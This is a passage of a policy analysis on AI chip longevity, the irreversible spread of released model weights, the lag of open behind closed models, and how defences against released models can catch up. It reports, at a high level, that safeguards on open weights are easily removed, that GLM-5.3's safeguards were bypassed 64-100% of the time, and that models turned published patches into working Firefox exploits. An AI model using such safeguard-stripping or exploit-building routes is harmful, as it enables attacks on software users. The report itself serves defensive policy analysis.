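Economists have studied this effect in cars since the early 1980s. Howard Gruenspecht analysed the 1981 US emissions standards, which applied only to new cars and made them more expensive. As Stavins recounts, Gruenspecht estimated that sales of new cars fell by 2% to 5% over the first five years as people held on to older, dirtier ones. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards. By 1990 they were 4.5% lower, because the old cars had worn out. The Kleinman Center's *Are vehicle air pollution standards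 effective, efficient, and equitable?* applies the same reasoning to appliances and homes.

The delay is longer for equipment that lasts longer. US law required new power plants to meet strict pollution limits but exempted existing ones. One study that Stavins cites found that environmental rules raised the age of plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, although it found that plant age had little effect on emissions. Another found that utilities ran their exempt plants harder because pollution controls made the new ones expensive to operate. If a rule covered only new AI chips, owners could likewise move the work they least want governments to see onto old ones.

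It is harder to estimate how strongly owners respond to prices. Jacobsen and van Benthem did so for used cars by comparing models whose resale values rose or fell with the price of petrol. When a model's value rose by 1%, the share of those cars that owners scrapped fell by about 0.7%. They calculated that 13% to 16% of the fuel savings expected from standards for new cars would be lost because people would keep old cars longer. If chips followed the same pattern and started from an attrition rate of 9% a year, a doubling of resale prices would cut the rate to about 5.5% and lengthen the half-life from seven years to twelve. There is no particular reason to expect chips to follow the pattern exactly, but higher resale prices would probably reduce their attrition too.

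In 2026, companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newest chips turned to the H100. Its rental price rose, and owners kept it in service. SemiAnalysis concluded that higher rental prices extend the economic life of existing GPUs. Much of the shortage came from rising demand, so a cut in supply might not have exactly the same effect. But owners would be in a similar position, since replacements are hard to get in both cases.

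The effect also depends on the kind of control. A ban on new chips would leave companies unable to upgrade. A rule that only requires new chips to report their location would barely change their price, and most companies would keep upgrading. The companies most likely to keep old chips would be those that want to avoid monitoring, which are also the ones governments worry about most.

### Power, spare parts and software

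Electricity costs could force old chips out of use even if no new chips replace them. Princeton CITP argues that an H100 becomes worthless once its power and cooling cost more than its computation can earn. Rents would probably have to fall a long way before owners switched off their H100s for this reason. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts. If the server and cooling double that, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the chip uses about 14 cents of electricity an hour. Even the low rent of December 2025 was 15 times that, though staff and buildings add to the owner's costs.

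Rents could fall that far if computation on newer chips became very cheap. A worldwide limit on chip production would prevent this. Under a ban against a single country, companies there might give up their old chips and rent newer ones abroad, unless the ban also covered rentals. A government or criminal group that needed to keep its work secret would have a reason to keep using its own chips, whatever they cost to run.

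Spare parts are a more serious problem for owners. Titan stayed in service as long as it did partly because Oak Ridge could have faulty circuit boards reworked, and under a strict ban owners might have no one to do that. They could repair some servers with parts from broken ones, but the stock would shrink faster than the GPU failure rate alone suggests. Large training runs also need spare chips on standby. Cui and colleagues project that big systems with Delta's reliability would need 5% to 20% more capacity than their jobs require. An owner who couldn't buy replacements would have to take that reserve from the existing stock. These losses matter most for large training runs, since someone running a finished model needs only a few servers and can wait for repairs.

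Software can lengthen or shorten a chip's useful life. So far it has extended the lives of old chips, for example by making the A100 faster, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that it can keep even old hardware productive for longer, according to Rajgopal. A manufacturer can stop updating a chip's software, but the versions owners already have will keep working with the models they were built for. Newer models would need software written for the old chips. Developers would write it if the whole world had to keep using today's chips, but if only one country were cut off, developers elsewhere would move on to newer hardware and that country's engineers would have to adapt each new model themselves.

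## How released model weights spread, persist and improve

Even well-cooled AI chips fail at a rate of a few per cent a year, but model weights don't wear out. Every copy of the file is identical to the original, so a model from a stranger works as well as the one its developer published. The new owner can check that the copy is identical by comparing a short digital fingerprint of the file with the developer's.

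### Why copies do not run out

Model weights are also easy to copy. Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that Moonshot published in July 2026, takes up about 1.4 terabytes. A one-gigabit internet connection, which many homes have, can transfer that in a little over three hours.

Individual copies do disappear, because people delete files and throw away drives, but this hardly affects the survival of the model. Suppose that 1,000 people hold a copy and that each has a 50% chance of deleting it in any given year. After five years, a particular copy has a 1 in 32 chance of still existing, so about 31 copies would remain on average. The chance that none remains is

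(31/32)^1000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^−14

or about one in 60 trillion. Any of the remaining holders could then put the model back into circulation within hours. In reality people's decisions are not independent, since many delete an outdated model at about the same time. But anyone who wants it for a harmful purpose has a reason to keep it.

Nobody has to register copies of a model, so a government that erased 99% of them could not know it had reached 99%. The remaining 1% would be enough to replace the copies it had erased.

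### The leak of Meta's LLaMA

The best-known attempt to get weights back began in March 2023. On February 24, Meta had announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and offered it only to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

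Meta sent takedown requests to websites. GitHub, where programmers share code, removed a script that downloaded LLaMA's weights. This made the model harder to find for a while, but BitTorrent users went on sharing it.

People also began improving it. Within days, a programmer had written software that ran the smallest LLaMA on a laptop. By mid-March, researchers at Stanford University had turned the same model into Alpaca, a chatbot that followed instructions, for less than $600. They soon took their public demo offline, partly because of safety concerns, but others had already reproduced the work. In July, Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

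LLaMA should have been easier to recall than most of today's open models. Meta had given it to a limited group, arguably had legal grounds to recall it, and acted within weeks. A developer that publishes a model under a permissive licence has none of these advantages.

### Downloads, derivatives and use

Meta counted one billion downloads of its Llama models by March 2025. That September, Alibaba reported more than 600 million downloads of its open models, most of them in the Qwen family, and more than 170,000 models that other people had derived from them.

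These figures are a poor measure of how many people hold a copy. One company's servers may download the same model thousands of times, while copies that people pass on privately aren't counted. Many derivatives are only compressed versions of the original. But even a trivial derivative matters for a recall, because it contains nearly everything the original learned and would stay online if a website removed only the original.

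Use of open models has also grown. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day by August. That was twice the volume that OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March. Fireworks can identify its customers and refuse to serve them, so much of this use passes through companies that a government could regulate. Such figures don't include people who run their own copies.

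### How far released models trail the best closed ones

The most widely used measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests into one scale. It accounts for each test's difficulty, so models don't all have to take the same tests. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, though the data were consistent with anything from about one month to just over five. At times there was no gap. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

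In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers found the best open model available and the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Four months is well within the range of the earlier estimate, so the two figures don't show that the gap widened.

The four-month figure also somewhat favors open models, because it counts a model as having caught up when its score is slightly lower but within the margin of error. If an open model has to score higher than the closed one, the lag rises to six months. The gap in points suggests a similar lag. It averaged 8 points, and the best closed models have been gaining 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so the gap equals about seven months of progress.

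*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives more recent figures, based on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the level Anthropic's closed model Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures depend on the date, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released it in November.

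The measured gap also depends heavily on the choice of index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) found that Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind American models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, but four to five months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tests and short programming problems, which are strengths of the recent Chinese models.

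**Public and private tests.** Developers can train a model on problems like those in a published test, which raises its score more than its general ability. This is harder to do when the questions are secret. In 2026, open models trailed by roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. On both sets, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, and has grown since.

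The private figure may overstate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse. Some private tests have also been partly exposed to the developers of closed models. Still, Epoch AI sees signs that open models do worse on private tests, and Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 for their daily work even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their own set of benchmarks. Eight to ten months may therefore be the more accurate estimate for unfamiliar tasks.

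For policy, how far open models lag behind closed ones in dangerous skills matters more than how far they lag in general. In July 2026, AISI published computer security tests of two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In the first part, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from work for a technically minded beginner to problems for experts with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as a closed model from five months earlier.

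The second part simulated whole networks. In one, an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this part weaker evidence because it has only a few networks, and they lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. The two parts together gave a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months that AISI had measured for most of 2025.

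AISI warned that its result could not show whether open models would match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. Three months later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave a partial answer in *The Epoch Brief*. On a version of Epoch AI's index limited to computer security, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 160, above the best closed model of March (157) but below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). It lagged closed models by six to seven months, and the best of them had by then reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

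Researchers at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, put the same model somewhat closer to the frontier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found it highly capable of building complete attacks on its own, an ability Anthropic had first announced in Mythos Preview about five months earlier. They assessed a particular ability, whereas Epoch AI's index measures overall capability, so a model can have that ability and still trail on the index.

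| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average for January to May | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Private benchmarks, 2026 | Reasoning, mathematics and other tasks with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer security, short tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
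| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Computer security, combined index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability on one day | 3 months |

People also disagree about whether open models are catching up. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They find that this time roughly halved with each era. It was 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models, which began in September 2024, and 4.8 months in the current era of agents. This is consistent with the wider gap on private tests, because open developers may copy each breakthrough faster than the last while closed developers, who now release models much more often, have already moved on to better ones.

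Each of these lags is the age of the closed model that today's best open model can match. Open developers will need longer than that to match today's best closed model if closed models have recently started improving faster. In July, scaling01 estimated that the two leading Chinese open developers would need nearly nine months from the release of Mythos Preview to match it. Moonshot passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index in November, seven months after Mythos Preview was released. Fable 5 scores about the same as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, but Raschka's index may favour Moonshot's models.

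The figures also leave out models that developers have finished but not released. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 was released 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. A developer's staff may therefore be using a model considerably better than any in these comparisons.

These disagreements matter less than they might seem to for a government deciding whether to control new releases. Depending on the measure, the best downloadable model in early December 2026 matched the best closed models from some time between February and September. That level of ability would remain available for good even if every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow. A longer lag gives defenders more time to prepare, but it doesn't reduce the number of models already released.

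### What it takes to run a released model

To run a model at full speed, its owner has to fit all the weights into the memory of the chips. The size of the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the space that each one takes up. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* gives 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each. Eight bits make one byte, so the weights need

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

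An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 1,400 gigabytes of weights need at least 18 of them. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and H100s usually come in servers of eight, so in practice someone would use three servers, or 24 chips. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour per H100, that costs about $66 an hour, or $48,000 a month.

That is too much for most individuals to pay for long, but a government or a successful criminal group could easily afford it. The number of chips needed is also tiny compared with the world's stock. If governments had located 95% of the 2025 stock, about a million H100s would still be uncounted. Those could run more than 40,000 copies of Kimi K3 at once, and each copy could serve many users. Newer chips have more memory, so a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300s, which has over two terabytes, can hold the whole model.

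AI chips are not strictly necessary either. Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters, or 52 gigabytes, for each token it produces. An ordinary server with two terabytes of standard memory can hold the model, and if it reads that memory at 500 gigabytes a second, it could produce at most about ten tokens a second. That would be far too slow for a large fraud operation running thousands of conversations at once, but usable for one patient person. Limits on AI chips therefore restrict how much people can do with the largest open models more than they restrict who can use them at all.

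Smaller models run on much cheaper equipment. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a single consumer graphics card caught up with the world's best models within a year. That still seemed to hold in early 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, was released in February and scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had led the world 11 months earlier with 144.6. At four bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

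The comparison is rough because the confidence interval for the Qwen model runs from 141 to 151, compressing a model to four bits can reduce its ability, and small models' scores may depend even more than large models' on how closely the tests resemble their training. The lag on unfamiliar tasks could well be somewhat more than a year. But controls on data-centre chips do not affect gaming cards that people already own.

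### How a released model improves

A set of weights never changes by itself, but people can get better performance from it in several ways and use it to make new models at a small fraction of the original cost.

**Further training.** Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on chosen examples, to teach it a skill or a style. It is part of post-training, the stage after the main training run. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

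Further training can improve a released model substantially. DeepSeek's R1 started from the weights of its earlier model V3. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, V3 scored 133 and the May 2025 version of R1 scored 142. At the pace of the best closed models, a nine-point gain takes almost eight months. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that R1 took 4.0 × 10^24, including the compute used for V3. The extra training therefore added only about a fifth to V3's total. A thousand H100s running at 40% of full speed could do this in about three weeks.

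More recently, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest American models. Two months later, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai ran that comparison itself, and GLM-5.3 does less well on Epoch AI's broader index. Even so, Z.ai quickly improved on a base model that anyone could already download.

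In both cases the developer did the work with its own data and experienced staff, so an outsider with the same weights would probably achieve less. But outsiders do build on released models, including the Stanford team that made Alpaca and most of the people who made the 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's models.

**Better tools and prompting software.** A language model becomes more useful when other software lets it search the web, run programs, keep notes and check its own work. Programmers call this software a scaffold or harness, and improving it doesn't require changing the model's weights. In a 2023 review, *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much training computation would have produced the same gain as each such technique. For most of the techniques they examined, it was more than five times as much as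 the model had used, and for some more than 20 times. The review relied on published results from different tasks rather than new experiments, so its figures are only a rough guide. They also describe older models, and current ones come with more of these techniques built in.

A harness that works well with one model often works with others, so when programmers improve a harness for next year's models, people who have last year's weights can usually use it too.

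Many models do better when they use more computation per answer by writing out a long chain of reasoning first. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138 without such reasoning and 142.4 with up to 32,000 tokens of it, a gain equal to about four months of progress at the frontier. Sonnet is a closed model, but open models use the same method.

The returns from longer reasoning fall off quickly. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gained two points from its first 16,000 tokens of reasoning, less than one point from the next 16,000 and almost nothing from another 32,000.

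Cheap models also allow more attempts. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, someone could try a harder problem 44 times with the open model for the price of one try with the closed one. Repeated attempts help most when it is easy to tell whether one has worked, as it is when breaking into a computer. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on a recent version of Firefox using about $1,000 worth of computation.

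**Distillation into smaller models.** In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. DeepSeek released R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and used its answers to train a 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family. The small model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, without distillation, solved only 47%. Distillation eases the hardware limits above over time, because an ability that first needs three servers may later fit on a gaming card. Developers of open models also distil from closed ones, which helps them catch up without equal computing power.

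**Loss of safeguards.** Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can usually undo this training with little effort, according to AISI. The safeguards of open models are often weak to begin with. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. A released model's safety behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what its users can eventually do with it.

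### What limits the gains

A stock of released weights can thus become more useful over time even if nobody adds to it. But the improvement has limits, most of which come from the base model.

Post-training mainly teaches a model to use what it has already learned, which limits how much it can improve an old model. The largest version of Llama 2, released in July 2023, scored 113 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 152. Thousands of people have fine-tuned Llama 2, but nobody has brought it close to 152. Nearly all of the 39-point difference came from new base models trained with far more computation and better data.

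The easiest gains may also be gone. V3 improved so much in early 2025 because DeepSeek had given it little training in reasoning. Today's open models get a lot of it before release, so the next round of post-training will probably improve them less, unless someone discovers another method as powerful as reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

More computation doesn't always help a model that gets stuck. In AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, despite a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the technical skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan coherent. Better tools might help with planning, but a lack of technical skill would probably require a stronger model.

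A model's knowledge also stops at the date of its training data. It can look up newer information, but it will be less familiar with newer software than a model trained on that software.

If developers stopped releasing new weights in December 2026, the jump from V3 to R1 would be a reasonable upper guess for how much known methods could still improve the best open model. That gain would be spread over a few years as people found better ways to use the model, whereas at the recent pace of releases it takes perhaps eight months. Ending releases would therefore greatly slow the improvement of open models, but anyone who had copied the existing weights would still have them.

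## How the danger of a released model changes as defences improve

The harm people can do with a released model depends partly on what they attack. In April 2017, hackers published EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers that most experts attribute to the US National Security Agency. Nobody could take it back, and people can still find copies today. But it doesn't work on computers with the fix that Microsoft released a month before the leak. The tool hasn't changed, but it has become far less dangerous because people have updated or replaced most of the computers it worked on.

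Released AI models could become less dangerous in the same way. How much less dangerous depends on the kind of harm and on whether defenders finish their repairs before attackers get the model.

### Relative harms and fixed-level harms

In much of cybersecurity, the danger of a released model depends on the attacker's lead over the defender, because a software maker can use the same model or a better one to find and repair the same flaws. The same weights can therefore do less of this kind of harm as defenders improve.

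A fixed-level harm takes the same amount of help from a model, however good other models become. The example people fear most is biological weapons. If a model could guide a beginner past the main obstacles to making one, it could still do so ten years later. Better models would reduce the danger only if someone used them to produce vaccines, detection systems or other protection.

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, and puts attacks on critical infrastructure in the fixed group, together with biological weapons. Whether those attacks belong there depends partly on the defenders. The classification makes sense for a power company that never updates its software, since a model that can break in today will still be able to in 2036. But if the company keeps improving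 its defences, the capability an attacker needs keeps rising, and a model's danger depends on how capable it is relative to the current defences.

### The lag as preparation time

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why defenders usually get some warning before a dangerous capability spreads. When training becomes more efficient, more people can afford to reach a given level of capability, which the paper calls the access effect. The companies with the most computing power can also use the efficiency gain to reach higher levels, which it calls the performance effect. Capabilities therefore spread, but the leaders stay ahead and tend to discover dangerous ones first. The paper recommends that these companies test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, so that governments can prepare for wide access to them.

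Toner calls the time this gives defenders an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available. Governments can lengthen it by forecasting better or by delaying wide release. Toner supports limited delays but opposes trying to permanently keep a fixed level of capability out of circulation. As the cost of reaching that level falls, a government would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success.

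*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to limits on what models can do, and groups adaptive measures by the stage at which they interrupt a harm. In the case of an attack on a hospital's computers, police could deter the attackers, the hospital could fix the flaws they would use, and good backups would let it recover quickly if they got in anyway. Backups help against any attacker with any model, so they remain useful when a new model comes out.

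AISI applied the idea to cybersecurity in 2026. It had measured a lag of four to seven months, which it described as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. It considers this window short and notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already urged organisations to get basic security in order and use AI in their defences.

Whether a window is long enough depends on how long the defence takes:

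unprotected time = time the defence takes − time between the warning and wide availability

If the result is negative, the defence is ready early, so the unprotected time is zero. The table uses a five-month warning, which is within AISI's range, and shows what another six months would add. The defence times are illustrative.

| Time the defence takes | Unprotected time with 5 months' warning | Unprotected time with 11 months' warning |
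|---|---|---|
| 1 week, such as a browser update | None | None |
| 12 months, such as replacing a hospital's network | 7 months | 1 month |
| 5 years, such as replacing old industrial equipment | 55 months | 49 months |
| No defence exists | Unlimited | Unlimited, but starts 6 months later |

An extra six months helps the hospital most, because it can nearly finish its work in that time. The extra time doesn't help the browser and helps the industrial equipment only a little.

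### What defenders did with a five-month head start

In April 2026, Anthropic gave defenders a head start by offering Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone. Axios reported that Z.ai added a short delay, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards while selected security partners had access to the model in controlled environments.

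Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser shows how much a well-organised defender can do. Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws found with help from Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then 271 identified by an early version of Mythos Preview, according to its *The zero-days are numbered*. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called 271 an extraordinary number. In April as a whole, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). That is about 14 times its usual monthly rate.

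Each of those repairs permanently removes a flaw that a released model could have exploited. But new code keeps introducing flaws, so the total falls only while repairs outnumber additions. Mozilla had early access to the model and engineers who could work on the results around the clock. Many organisations without either will have to rely on updates from others.

### How repairs can help attackers

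Attackers can also learn where a flaw was from its published fix. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix in the code before the update that contains it reaches users. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. Few attackers could exploit it in the past, because doing so took scarce expertise.

Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open model, on the six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26. They gave it only the information that was public when each version came out. The model built working attacks on all six from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It had up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest success took 12 hours. The computation cost about $1,000 per version.

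The low price excludes much of the work. The whole Firefox project, including early experiments and a realistic test environment, cost more than $100,000, so a newcomer would probably spend far more than $1,000 to succeed for the first time. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computation. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They also found an unpublished flaw and reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the October 27 release.

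The result is evidence against the idea that a released model steadily becomes harmless. Mozilla had made Firefox much safer since the spring, partly by using a better model than GLM-5.3, but GLM-5.3 still broke into every version the researchers tried. As long as developers publish fixes before users have them, each fix gives people with old weights a new chance to attack.

However, defenders can greatly shorten that opportunity. Both browsers now ship weekly updates. If an attacker needs two days to build an attack on a new release and the next release closes the hole on day seven, the attack is useful for five days. With a release every four weeks, it would be useful for 26. Ament and colleagues also recommend that developers keep security fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship, and move them from test versions to the public release more quickly. Either change would help against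 attacks built with any model in circulation.

Keeping source code secret offers less protection than it used to. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn some Windows patches into working attacks without the source code. Epoch AI hasn't tested whether open models can do this, but expects the threat to grow as these models improve.

### How quickly organisations install updates

A software fix protects a system only once it is installed. Browsers mostly update themselves, but hospitals, factories and government agencies often test an update first, wait for a quiet night to install it, or don't know which of their machines need it.

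Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws that the US government lists as already exploited, which organisations have good reason to fix first. Organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of these flaws, and about 8% were still open after a year. The 2025 edition examined firewalls and other devices at the edge of company networks, which attackers can reach directly from the internet. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in these devices during the year, and the median fix took 32 days.

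Attacks can do serious harm during a delay of that length. The malicious program WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread around the world on May 12, 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. It infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England.

Organisations may install repairs faster now than when the Verizon reports were written, especially after the warnings of spring 2026. But if half of them still need weeks, an attacker who can build an attack in two days has many targets. The five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 were enough time to repair a great deal of software, but probably not enough for everyone to install the repairs.

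### Whether attacks have increased

In June and September 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked US adults whether they had experienced a cyber incident. They found no detectable increase in the share who had, according to Edelman in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*. If open models had already overwhelmed defences, ordinary people might have noticed. The result is evidence against the idea that a sharp jump in model capability immediately causes a wave of attacks on the public.

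Polls like these can miss a lot, though. People often don't know that someone has broken into their computer or stolen their data from a company. Attacks on businesses and public agencies may not affect individuals for months, and a single attack on a power grid could do more damage than thousands of stolen passwords. Small increases are also hard to detect. If two polls of 1,000 people each found that 10% and then 12% had experienced an incident, the difference would not be statistically significant, even though it could mean millions more victims.

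The September poll took place only weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, so the results reflect the closed models of the spring more than GLM-5.3.

Later reports are less reassuring. Sygnia, a company that helps victims of cyberattacks, counted three times as many attacks in October as a year earlier. On October 29, it turned away as many companies as in the first six months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026). Reuters' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) described a similar shortage of help across the industry. But some other firms' numbers stayed close to last year's, and Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (2026) also reported that not all companies see themselves as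 overwhelmed.

These are the firms' own counts, and the firms profit when customers worry about attacks. Even if the increase is real, the counts don't show how many attackers used AI, or whether they used open or closed models. An increase in October would be consistent with preparation time having run out too soon, but a couple of months of uneven data can't establish that it did.

### Biological weapons and the things a model cannot supply

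The evidence on biology is harder to interpret because nobody can wait for incidents to see whether the fears are justified. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats. Toner concluded from this that the adaptation buffer for that capability had already begun.

Two studies published in 2026 compared beginners who could use language models with beginners who had only the internet, and got very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which tested them on problems solvable at a computer, those with models were about four times as accurate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial with 153 people in a laboratory. About 5% of those with models completed the whole series of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without,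 a difference that chance could easily explain. Those with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

These results suggest that models in 2025 helped much more with knowledge than with practical work. The results may understate the help available now, since anyone can download models that outperform the ones in the laboratory trial. If a future open model crosses the level that people fear, later improvements in closed models won't reduce what people can learn from it.

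An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a model, and governments can control some of these. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking of dangerous materials, and tests by trusted experts to find gaps in both.

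Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialised companies, and those that screen orders check what each one contains and who placed it before filling it. Screening controls the flow of new DNA, but it also affects people who use the existing stock of AI models. Someone who runs an old model at home with its safeguards removed still has to order the DNA, so the government doesn't need to know who holds which weights. A control on ammunition can affect unregistered guns in the same way.

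Screening works only as well as its coverage, so suppliers in many countries have to take part, and a state with its own laboratories may not need to order anything. It should be most effective against beginners with few resources, who depend most on outside suppliers and would benefit most from a capable model.

Other measures reduce the damage if an attack happens anyway. Toner suggests faster disease detection, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines that work against many pathogens at once. These would also help in a natural pandemic, so governments can justify paying for them without being certain about the AI risk. Cyberattacks have fewer chokepoints than biological attacks, because an attacker needs little besides a computer and an internet connection.

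### When attackers keep the advantage

Time to prepare helps little against a harm that has no good defence. A pathogen could spread around the world before anyone had made enough vaccine, and an attack might always be cheaper than protecting everyone from it. Attackers also have a lasting advantage against some computer systems, because the owner has to close every way in and some of the old equipment in power stations and hospitals can't be updated.

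Kapoor and Narayanan reply that attackers have gained an advantage before and then lost it. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers could bring down leading shopping websites. Companies responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws. Automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human can match have been free to download for years, and defenders have benefited from them because they know their own systems best. They accept that the transition to AI won't be smooth and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and they want governments to pay for testing and repairs to those systems.

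The history is encouraging, but those defences developed over many years, whereas open models now follow closed ones within months. The history also comes from computer security, where a company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, and biology has no comparable way to deliver one.

Toner accepts that preparation may fail. The necessary changes may be too difficult, several new threats may arrive at once, or someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end a buffer without any new release. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people, because society has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than itself.

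The case for adaptation therefore rests partly on the weakness of the alternative, permanent restrictions. If a dangerous capability keeps getting cheaper, restrictions will eventually fail whether or not a defence exists. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo them, and that the damage would be greater in a society that had relied on them alone. These are good reasons to invest in defences early, but they don't show that the defences will be good enough.

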